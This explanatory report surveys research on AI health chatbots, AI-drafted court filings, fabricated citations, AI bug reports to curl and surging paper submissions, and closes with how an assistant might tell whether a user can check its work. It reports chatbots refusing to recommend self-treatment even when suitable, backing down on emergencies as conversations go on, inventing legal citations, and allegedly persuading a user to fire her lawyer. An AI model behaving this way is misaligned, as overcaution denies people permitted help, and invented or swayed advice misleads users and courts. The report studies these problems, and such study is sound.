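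Better scores on medical exams would not guarantee that people using a chatbot identify their condition correctly. Some models in the experiment scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using them got that scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss the cases in which real users go wrong.

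### When the software asks the questions

A user does not need to know which facts matter if the software prompts the user for them. An experiment in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* compared ChatGPT with Ada, an app built to assess symptoms. Participants judged how urgently a case needed care before and after using one of the tools.

The share of correct judgements rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, going from 54.8 to 54.2 per cent. Most of the difference came from cases that people could safely treat at home. Participants recognised 13.1 per cent of these before using Ada and 36.9 per cent afterwards, but with ChatGPT the share fell from 16.3 to 8.1 per cent. Using ChatGPT seems to have led people to think that minor problems needed a doctor.

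In this experiment, ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than overreliance. When Ada gave correct advice to people who had been wrong at first, only 63 of 170 changed their minds. When it gave wrong advice to people who had been right, 21 of 29 kept their original answer.

Breda and colleagues at Google tested whether a chatbot diagnoses people with real symptoms more accurately when it interviews them first. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their health problems to one of five versions of a chatbot. The basic version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. On average, the interviewing versions were 28 per cent more accurate than the basic one. A fixed list of the questions taught in medical training worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

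The researchers counted a result as accurate if one of the top five suggestions matched the diagnosis the participant later reported getting from a doctor or other provider. On a subset of 517 cases, the chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who had read the same conversations. The doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so this does not show that the chatbot would do better than an ordinary appointment. Still, the study is strong evidence that interviews bring out facts users omit when they lead the conversation.

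The experiment scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, but did not test what people concluded from the list or did next. Participants in the Oxford experiment chose badly from two or three possible diagnoses, and a user who receives five has more to choose from.

Some health questions require less judgement. In an Australian comparison, *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, people used either Microsoft Copilot or Google to find their way around the health system. Copilot users did better on two of the eight tasks, including naming the service that handles applications for an aged care assessment, and there was no clear difference on the other six. A person can confirm the name of a service by visiting its website.

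### Tests of newer products

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health product, in January 2026. The next month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 per cent of emergencies. The researchers wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

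The 52 per cent error rate comes from 33 errors in 64 responses, which covered only two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health gave the right answer all 128 times, so the 52 per cent is not an error rate for emergencies in general. The product did worst when the danger lay in how an illness was developing, and laypeople would probably also find those cases hardest to recognise.

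In borderline cases, the recommendation also changed more often if the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms (13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent by default). Nearly all the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable.

More worryingly, when a message described only the symptoms of a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When the message also included his normal laboratory results, the banner appeared in none of 16. Users who do not know about the banner cannot notice that it is missing.

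Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the 52 per cent came from the test's format, which required ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter and did not let it ask questions. They ran the basic versions of the same four emergency cases on six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the rates varied widely with the format. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

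*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on respiratory questions and included 50 responses per model to high-risk cases.

| Test | Model | Emergencies or high-risk cases under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Two hard-to-recognise emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 52% |
| Four textbook emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 0% |
| The two hard emergencies, original format | Six recent models | 17% |
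| The same, patient's own style, one-letter answer | Six recent models | 21% |
| The same, patient's own style, free answer | Six recent models | 50% |
| High-risk respiratory cases | ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% |
| High-risk respiratory cases | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% |
| High-risk respiratory cases | Grok 4.1 | 22% |

The 50 per cent in the fifth row is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those answers advised the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no such option, so the scorers counted them as "within 24 to 48 hours". Sixty per cent of the free answers also made the more urgent step depend on something the patient had to check or report. This is sensible if she can do the checking. A chatbot might tell somebody with asthma to go to hospital if she can't finish a sentence without stopping for breath, which anyone can test. If it tells her to go when her breathing "seems inadequate",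 she has to make the medical judgement herself.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a limit of all these tests. They begin with a case in which somebody has already chosen the relevant facts and put them in order, so the message that left out how a headache started would never appear in them.

Longer conversations can reveal other faults. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test health chatbots for programmes in South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots identified emergencies but then backed down as the conversation went on. Users would have given this behaviour high satisfaction ratings, since most people are relieved to hear they can stay at home. The developers fixed the faults they found before releasing the chatbots or expanding their use, although tests with simulated patients may have missed others.

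Chatbots can also be too cautious. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a German comparison of ChatGPT models on cases that included 13 suited to self-treatment. None of the 13 got the right answer from every model in every run, and most models never recommended self-treatment. This makes it less likely that chatbots talk large numbers of people out of seeing a doctor. But a person who wants to stay at home can still ignore the advice or keep asking until the answer changes.

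### Can laypeople recognise bad advice?

In KFF's May poll, 56 per cent of adults were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, as were 69 per cent of those who used AI for health at least monthly. Experimental results conflict on whether this confidence is justified.

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated answers to medical questions. Doctors on a health website had written some of the answers, and a language model had generated the rest, which physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy. An earlier version of the paper, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives average trust ratings of 4.26 for the accurate AI answers, 4.06 for the inaccurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors'. Participants trusted the inaccurate AI answers only 0.2 points less than the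 accurate ones, and about as much as the doctors' answers.

Laypeople did better in a 2025 survey reported in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The 115 participants judged 15 short exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Averaged over the exchanges, 75 per cent agreed that accurate advice was accurate, and 23 per cent said the same of inaccurate advice. If a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, someone who judges its advice this well could be 93 per cent confident in the advice that seems accurate to her.

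No clinician confirmed which advice was accurate, and an AI tool was asked to write the inaccurate examples, so some of the errors may have been easier to spot than those chatbots make in practice. Detection also varied with the problem. Only 11 per cent accepted the bad advice about heartburn, but 36 per cent accepted it about a headache with disturbed vision. Most adults have had heartburn or know somebody who has, and that experience may have helped them more than any general skill at judging chatbots.

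A third comparison suggests that laypeople and experts often judge the same answers differently. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes how Zada and colleagues tested 94 ChatGPT answers to incomplete descriptions of symptoms. Experts and non-experts agreed on only 34 per cent of the answers.

Doctors can correct a patient's mistake only if they hear about it. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* reports that 90 of 115 respondents had never discussed information from AI with a health professional. People affected by rare diseases may not be typical, but the result suggests that follow-up appointments do not always include a check of what the chatbot said.

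Most of these studies also asked people what they thought or would do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, notes that experiments on chatbot advice mostly measured intentions rather than whether people followed the advice or sought care. To find out, researchers would have to follow real patients from their chatbot conversation to their diagnosis.

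### What single cases show

Doctors have reported at least one serious poisoning after a person followed a chatbot's advice. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who went to hospital with bromism, or bromide poisoning, after following its advice on how to eat less salt.

Published cases cannot show how often people are harmed by following a chatbot's health advice. Tens of millions of people may ask ChatGPT about health on a single day, and nobody knows how many follow bad advice. Doctors are also more likely to write up a strange case than an ordinary one. Bromide poisoning is rare enough to deserve an article, but a man who stays at home with chest pain because a chatbot suggested heartburn looks like any other patient who came in late. Published cases could therefore mislead readers about which harms are common.

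Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper article about a child with chronic pain that 17 doctors had failed to explain before ChatGPT suggested the cause. The case shows that a chatbot can help a family, but such stories don't show how often chatbots help, because people rarely write to a newspaper about a suggestion that came to nothing.

### People without a doctor to ask

Without a chatbot, some users would probably get no advice from anyone with medical training. In KFF's first poll, 19 per cent of those who used AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, as did 32 per cent of those with household incomes below $40,000. Among users under 30, 38 per cent said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

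A chatbot can help these people if it leads them to better decisions than they would make alone, even if it is not as good as a doctor. ChatGPT Health's record on strokes and severe allergic reactions suggests that a recent product can recognise the best-known emergencies. In the comparison with Ada, people recognised 68 per cent of emergencies before using ChatGPT and 91 per cent afterwards, although there were too few emergencies to rule out chance. In Gallup's survey, 22 per cent of people who had used AI for health said it had helped them identify a problem earlier. Eleven per cent of recent users said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe, but this figure leaves out any unsafe advice they did not recognise.

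People with poor access to care may also get worse answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy was 78 per cent when a message included findings such as laboratory results and vital signs, and 55 per cent when it contained only symptoms and history. In one case, a young man had a viral sore throat. When the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health told him to stay at home all 16 times. Without the test, it told him to see a doctor 13 times out of 16, which a patient who could not afford the appointment would be unable to do.

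## Who receives the work that was never checked

When a patient sees a doctor about a viral sore throat because a chatbot advised it, he passes on a question he could not answer himself. The doctor expects such questions and is paid to answer them. People also pass on lawsuits, bug reports and research papers that they could not check. The judges, programmers and reviewers who receive this work did not choose it, and most cannot charge the sender for the time they spend reading it.

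### How the cost moves

Suppose a court filing takes ten hours to write and two hours to read. An AI assistant cuts the writing to one hour, but the reading still takes two, and people submit twice as many filings.

| | Filings | Hours of writing | Hours of reading | Readers' share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 17% |
| With the assistant | 200 | 200 | 400 | 67% |

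Writers and readers now spend half as many hours on filings in total, but readers spend twice as many as they did before. The engineers who corrected their colleagues' vibe-coded changes had the same problem, though they could at least ask what a change was for.

The time it took to write a complaint also used to discourage weak claims. Suppose the shop owner is thinking of suing her landlord, and winning would be worth 100 hours of her time. If the complaint takes ten hours to write, suing makes sense only if her chance of winning is above 10 per cent. If it takes one hour, her chance only has to be above 1 per cent. She doesn't count the court's two hours in either case.

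The effort of writing a complaint was never a very good filter. An outsider might have needed 200 hours to write one, or found it impossible, so people with strong claims and no lawyer stayed away too. When writing takes less effort, more claims arrive, both strong and weak, and the reader has to tell them apart.

Some readers can stop accepting work. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) gives the example of the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which received five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023 and temporarily closed to new ones. American federal courts cannot stop taking new cases, and only Congress can add judges.

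### Lawsuits without lawyers

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, about 11 per cent of cases involved someone who represented themselves (appeared "pro se"). The share reached 14.5 per cent in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024 and 16.8 per cent a year later. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 in 2026, as of May.

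Nearly all of the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, who brought an average of 19,705 cases a year between 2015 and 2022, and 39,167 in 2025. The number of self-represented defendants, who don't choose to be in court, fell slightly. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed about the same, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued, although some may have dropped their lawyers. The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the early work is setting out the facts in writing. There was almost none in patent and securities cases.

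These records cannot prove that chatbots caused the increase, because everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that rising household debt or the federal government's reduced enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025 could also explain the increase.

The retreat in 2025 came too late to explain the jump in the year ending in September 2024. The debt explanation relies partly on lenders suing people who cannot afford a lawyer. Those people would be defendants, and self-represented defendants did not become more common. Hardship could still have led more people to sue.

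Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year, including complaints by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that the published test of this detector did not cover legal writing. But the 800 older complaints are legal writing, and the single false alarm among them suggests that the detector rarely mistakes human-written complaints for AI text. This result does not show how much AI text the detector misses.

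Claims to Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes between workers and employers, have grown similarly. According to Dynamic Business, the Commission received just over 30,000 claims a year until about 2023 and 44,075 in 2024–25, and it expected 50,000 to 55,000 the following year. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports the Commission's preliminary finding that 40 to 50 per cent of applicants in dismissal and related disputes use AI to prepare their claims. Parliament had also widened the Commission's powers, but HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports that the Commission's president attributes the growth to traditional kinds of claim rather than to its new powers.

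### More access or more weak cases

Each new case also produces more docket entries, which record filings, orders and hearings. By the second quarter of 2025, a typical self-represented case produced 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before chatbots. Because there were also more cases, the total per court rose by 158 per cent. Lawyers' cases grew as well, from 18.2 entries to 22.5.

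TechSpot retells the story of Donald Sauve, a Minnesota man whose handwritten complaint asked for $275,000. The court dismissed it in less than a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later, with help from ChatGPT and Claude, he returned with a neatly typed complaint and 50 additional filings. A judge can no longer tell much about a complaint from how neatly it is typed. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) describes how Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, carefully reads each document from people without lawyers.

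Filings can increase without getting worse. Shah and Levy compared self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, and found that judges dismissed about 60 per cent of them before chatbots and 63 per cent afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 per cent, outright losses fell from 19 to 13 per cent, and outright wins stayed below 1 per cent.

Because the number of cases had roughly doubled, these similar percentages represent many more people. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and the number of cases judges had to dismiss rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Some of the additional settlements must have given people real access to justice. Others may be payments by defendants who found settling cheaper than paying their own lawyers, and the records do not separate the two.

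Cohen-Sasson's findings in *The New Pro Se* (2026) are less favourable. He scored 12,842 individual complaints for signs of AI drafting, such as sentences of similar length and words common in chatbot output. Among complaints not written on a court form, judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of those with high scores and 53.6 per cent of the rest. Cases with high-scoring complaints were also more likely to end before the defendant answered.

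The two papers are compatible. The excess of high-scoring complaints over the level before ChatGPT was 13.9 per cent. If that share of complaints has a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by only about one point, which is easy to miss in Shah and Levy's totals. Timing may also explain part of the 7.5-point difference, because high-scoring complaints are newer on average, and the recent cases that have already ended are disproportionately those that failed quickly.

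Apparent first-time filers submitted 79.4 per cent of the high-scoring complaints and 70.2 per cent of the others, so a few habitual litigants do not account for the high-scoring ones. *The New Pro Se* also finds that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who received a fee waiver fell from 42.3 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 35.9 per cent after it, so the new plaintiffs are not mainly people too poor to pay the filing fee.

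Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, drafted and filed complaints with his son in early 2025. He told Law360 that AI is a "game changer" for someone with no legal training who speaks English as a second language, and he has had some early success.

### Invented citations

A false citation in a court filing is the clearest example of checking being left to the reader. It takes almost no effort to write, but the opposing lawyer has to search for the case, search again in case the citation has a typo, and then explain the problem to the judge.

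Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It contained 1,455 decisions in May 2026. By October it had 2,184, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that his British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

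None of these figures is an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings contain false citations that no judge mentioned. Courts may also have become better at looking for them. The 587 entries for lawyers show that people who can check citations do not always do so. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting requests. Early GPT-4o models made far fewer false citations than GPT-3.5, but the improvement then stopped, and GPT-5.1 invented or garbled 6.57 per cent of its citations. Newer free models may do better. The newer models in the test also cited more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

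A small error rate becomes a large one over a whole document. High-scoring complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample had a median of about six citations per 1,000 words, so a complaint of 3,000 words would have about 18. If each citation had an independent 6.57 per cent chance of being false, the chance of at least one false citation would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0657)^{18} \approx 71\%.$$

Outsiders who want to check a citation may not have access to the sources they need. Many American judgments are available only in paid databases, and free versions often leave out the official page numbers, so readers can't confirm that a quotation is on the cited page. Large law firms and judges have access, which is another reason the checking falls to them. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where a free database covers every jurisdiction and a court can reasonably expect anyone to look up a case.

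Opponents also pay for this work. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) quotes a lawyer for employers who puts the extra cost of defending against a self-represented plaintiff at 10 to 15 per cent. Another described getting replies to her filings within an hour. Both lawyers represent the side that pays, and neither figure comes from a systematic count.

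In one case, a firm sought more than $210,000 for looking up false citations and answering what the judge called "bad faith" litigation. The judge awarded a little over $66,000. The plaintiff appealed with a 456-page opening brief that included at least two motions the judge had already criticised for false citations.

### Bug reports to curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data, and its maintainers used to pay a bounty to people who found security flaws in it. They received AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, sometimes in functions that did not exist. The reports were long and elaborate, and a maintainer had to verify each claim by hand. In *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, explains that so many poor reports arrived that the maintainers could not keep sorting through them.

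The curl project received seven reports within sixteen hours in January 2026, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. It stopped paying bounties at the end of that month.

Stenberg had tried gentler measures first. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he added a question asking people who submitted reports whether they had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat.

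TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes his notice, which blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Bad faith is different from being unable to check. A person who cannot read the code may sincerely believe the report, while another may know it is probably worthless and send it anyway because he loses nothing by trying and might be paid. The maintainer has the same work to do either way, but a better explanation of the report's weaknesses would help only the sincere reporter.

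AI also finds real flaws. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg can point to over a hundred AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. He still accepts valid reports but no longer pays for them. If models improve, a larger share of reports will be worth reading, but maintainers could receive reports of more real flaws than they have time to fix.

### Papers their authors may not understand

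In mathematics and theoretical computer science, even a correct result can leave work for the reader. The programme committee of STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, writes that AI has made it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems or the reasons for studying them. Such authors may be unable to answer basic questions after their talk or say what to try next, so somebody else has to work that out. Reviewers don't have to confirm a proof that a computer has checked, but they still have to decide whether the theorem matters.

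The STOC conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its public list for 2027 had 1,665 papers in early November 2026, about twice as many. The total was slightly above the top of the range the committee had considered likely. Even if only one of the 99 committee members reads each paper, each member will have about 17 to read.

The two counts do not have quite the same basis. The list dates from just after the paper deadline, when authors still had until 16 November to send a video or have their paper withdrawn. Reviewers may therefore have received fewer than 1,665 papers, but the new rules may already have discouraged some submissions. The list also does not show who used AI or who understood their work. A larger number of submissions may include a great deal of good research by people who can now do more of it.

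The committee reports that submissions also rose at two other theory conferences, by 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, went from 12,000 to 20,000 and then 60,000 in two years.

For 2027, the STOC committee allows each author to appear on at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and authors must disclose any substantial use of AI. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. The video instructions let reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

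### What each response filters out

These settings have tried different ways of returning some of the cost to the sender.

| Response | What it mainly stops | Good work it may also lose |
|---|---|---|
| At most five papers per author | Mass submission under one name | A productive researcher's sixth paper |
| A video by an author | Papers nobody on the team can explain | Correct results from people who do not understand them, or who speak badly |
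| A statement about AI use | Little, if admitting it brings a penalty | Honest people's work, if readers discount it |
| Fines | False citations by people who know the risk | Sound claims by people afraid of a fine |
| No payment for reports | Reports sent only in the hope of money | Flaws found by skilled people who need the pay |

A limit on submissions per author is easy to enforce but does nothing about a thousand newcomers who each send one paper. It also treats careful and careless authors alike. STOC's call for papers allows authors to request an exception if they give a reason.

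The video comes closer to addressing the actual problem. An author who understands her paper may need an afternoon to prepare it, while one who does not would have to learn the paper first. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, since 1,665 of them at 25 minutes each would take nearly 700 hours. But authors may use AI to prepare the presentation, so someone could read out an explanation he does not understand. Live questions would expose him more reliably but take more of the reviewers' time. The rule also deliberately excludes some correct results, including any by an outsider whose AI has proved something new that she cannot explain. That is reasonable for a conference whose purpose includes talks, but a journal meant only to publish true theorems would have less reason to adopt the rule.

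Disclosure seems to work only when people lose little by being honest. At curl, admitting to AI use could ruin a report's chances. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that their conference on fairness and accountability in computing has replaced its ban on AI-generated text with a duty to disclose it. An author can now disclose AI use and still have the paper accepted. Such a rule filters out very little, but it may help reviewers decide what to check most closely.

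eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed requiring everyone who files a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. The court later dropped the idea. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately. A person without a lawyer can often confirm that a case exists, but if she promises that her whole filing is accurate, she may be promising something she has no way of knowing.

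From the second half of 2023 to March 2026, courts fined at least 24 self-represented Americans over their use of AI, by Strom's count. A fine gives people a reason to check, but it can't deter somebody who has never heard that chatbots invent cases. Liu and colleagues found that court guides for people without lawyers did not mention AI, false citations or the penalties for them. Warning people about these risks first would make the fines fairer and more effective.

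Others want the developer to pay. Strom describes an insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. New York legislators are considering a bill that would ban AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue chatbot owners who break the ban. An effective ban would spare courts many weak cases but would also take the tool away from people like Zhong.

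Readers can also use AI themselves, so that nobody has to be turned away. STOC permits its reviewers to use AI, and it posts submissions publicly partly so that doing so doesn't breach confidentiality. If AI cut the reading time in the opening example from two hours per filing to one, the court could read 200 filings in the 200 hours it used to spend on 100. Liu and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-5 that caught every non-existent case planted in a set of legal excerpts, and 84 per cent of the real cases cited for something they did not support. It caught only 18 per cent of the wrong page references, because it searched the same free databases that a person without a lawyer would use.

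## How an assistant could tell that a user cannot check

Judges and software maintainers see unchecked work only after someone submits it. An assistant is involved earlier, while the user can still run another test or hire an expert. To help at that point, it would need a way to tell which parts of the work this user cannot check.

### What the assistant would have to estimate

The problem breaks down into three estimates: what the user knows, how visible errors in the task are, and how much an undetected error would cost. The first two determine $d$, the chance that she would find an important error in time. If $e$ is the chance that the work contains such an error and $L$ is the cost of leaving it there, the expected loss from undetected errors is

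$$e\,(1-d)\,L.$$

Here are some invented figures for the shop owner's booking site:

| Part of the site | Chance of an error | Chance she finds it | Cost if she doesn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 5% | 95% | $20 | $0.05 |
| Booking calendar | 5% | 90% | $200 | $1 |
| Access rules | 5% | 0% | $4,000 | $200 |

For a programmer who would find nine in ten faults in the access rules, the expected loss on that row would be $20.

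The assistant's confidence in its own answer is a fourth quantity, an estimate of $1-e$. In this example it is 95 per cent for every part of the site, so it gives the assistant no reason to treat the access rules differently from the opening hours. This estimate can also be wrong. Karnatak and colleagues point out that a system can be accurate and still overstate its certainty, or make something up and correctly flag it as unverified.

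*Who Should I Trust* (2023), a study of AI-assisted decisions, estimates a person's likely accuracy on each new case by predicting how she would have answered similar cases with known answers. It then compares that estimate with the AI's confidence. A simpler rule that favoured the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70 per cent would do so even on a case that the person would get right 95 per cent of the time. But the method estimates whether she could answer correctly herself, which can be very different from whether she could spot a mistake, as the sudoku showed.

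### Reading expertise from a transcript

The expertise ratings in Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code, which went along with higher success rates, came from a language model that looked for three signals:

- how precisely the user frames her instructions;
- what she asks Claude to verify;
- whether she tends to correct Claude or Claude tends to correct her.

The shop owner would give mixed signals about whether she can check Claude's work. Her instruction to "make it secure" is vague, but "customers can cancel free of charge until noon the day before" is precise. She would ask Claude to verify that reminders arrive, but she would correct it about her prices. The rating of her ability to check applies only to the current task.

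Anthropic built the classifier to study finished transcripts, so it would have to work much earlier to warn people. In a typical session, the user sends about four messages and Claude takes around ten actions in response to each, so most of the site may exist before either has corrected the other. The classifier would also have to rate each part of the job separately instead of giving one score for the whole session.

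The third signal, that a user never corrects Claude, is hard to interpret because Claude may have made no mistakes or the user may have been unable to see them. Researchers would therefore need to train and test a classifier for warnings on work with known errors, where they can record which errors each person finds.

Mistakes in individual ratings also matter more in a warning system than in an analysis of 400,000 sessions. Random mistakes largely average out across that many sessions, but each warning goes to one person about one task. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on most sessions, but adds that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard. It is therefore unclear how often a single rating is right.

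### How accurate other methods are

The most direct test, *RecQuest* (2025), compared language models' guesses about people's knowledge with those people's test scores. In the study, 515 people took a test about a product such as bicycles or laptops and then discussed the product with a shopping assistant. Language models read the conversations and sorted people into novices (the bottom fifth of scores), experts (the top fifth) and intermediates (everyone else). They were right between 21 and 52 per cent of the time, depending on the model and method. The middle group should contain about 60 per cent of people, so a program that always answered "intermediate" would probably have done at least as well.

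Experts mentioned an average of nine specific product features per conversation, compared with just under seven for novices. That difference is too small to reliably identify an individual as an expert or a novice.

In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) added information about typing. They recorded 1,270 queries from 40 people, mainly university students, and measured pauses, typing speed and backspace use. On a five-level scale, their system's estimates differed from people's own ratings by an average of 0.40 levels. The best earlier method they tested was off by 1.16, which is worse than always answering "novice". That would have been off by about 0.95, since about half of the queries were rated "novice".

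The typing accounted for less than half of the improvement. With text alone, the system was off by 0.49 levels. Both versions had seen ten earlier queries from the same person, along with that person's ratings of their own expertise, and the system did worse when the examples came from other people. An assistant talking with the shop owner for the first time would have no such examples. Even if she rated her own expertise, that might not help much, because in *RecQuest* people's self-ratings were only weakly related to their test scores.

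Some studies report much higher accuracy, but for easier problems. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity to infer a user's age, gender, education and social status from synthetic conversations. The classifiers were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined this result and found that a program using only words and short strings of letters did about as well (97 per cent on education, against 96 for the original), because the simulated users' wording revealed these traits.

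Real users reveal less about themselves. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a frontier model, Kimi K2.6, could infer people's backgrounds from about 7,500 real conversations. On education it scored 33.0 out of 100, while random guessing would have scored 33.3. Education is also only loosely related to expertise in a task, since a senior engineer can be a beginner in a new programming language.

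An assistant could also watch what people do with its answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people as they solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. People who missed more of the errors tended to skip the instructions, copy whole passages and keep returning to the chatbot's answers, while those who missed fewer tended to read the task carefully and edit what they pasted.

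The researchers found these patterns after the fact and have not yet tested a detector on new users. It would probably find people who could check but don't, such as the lawyers in Mata, but it might miss a careful shop owner making her twentieth test booking.

### Marks of a task that hides its errors

An assistant can learn something about the risk from the task itself, without judging the user at all. Three observable marks might show that errors will stay hidden:

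| Mark | Booking calendar | Access rules |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user run a test that bad work would fail? | Yes, by booking the same slot twice | Only if somebody tells her what to test |
| How long before a bad outcome appears? | Days | Months, or never |
| Does a failure make itself known? | Yes, two customers arrive at once | No, the site keeps working |

These proposed marks still need testing. The audits of published applications give some reason to think they would help, since most of the confirmed flaws were in sites that appeared to work. To apply the marks, an agent could go through each part of a job and describe what the user would see if that part were wrong. If she would see nothing, she cannot be expected to notice the error. Researchers could test this by planting errors in finished work, having the agent predict which ones outsiders will miss, and comparing its predictions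 with the errors they do miss.

The work itself sometimes also shows how much harm an error could do. An agent working on a website can see whether the site stores strangers' phone numbers, takes payments or is about to go public. A chatbot asked to draft a lease has less information, because the request may look the same whether it comes from a landlord or from a law student doing homework.

### When most warnings are wrong

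Even a fairly good detector can give mostly wrong warnings if the problem it looks for is uncommon. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 sessions the work is beyond what the user can check. A detector that catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others gives 160 correct warnings and 80 wrong ones. If the work is beyond the user in only 50 sessions, the same detector gives 40 correct warnings and 95 wrong ones.

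In general, if a share $b$ of sessions is beyond the user, the share of warnings that are right is

$$\frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.1\,(1-b)}.$$

Nobody has measured $b$, but there is a rough guide to what people could do alone. Anthropic (2026) had Claude estimate, for conversations from November 2025, whether the user could have completed the task without it. The estimate was 82 per cent for a group of software development requests and 96 per cent for a group of everyday personal ones. If people could check exactly what they could do, the detector would perform as follows:

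| Sessions (per 1,000) | Beyond the user | Right warnings | Wrong warnings | Missed | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 200 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| Software requests | 180 | 144 | 82 | 36 | 64% |
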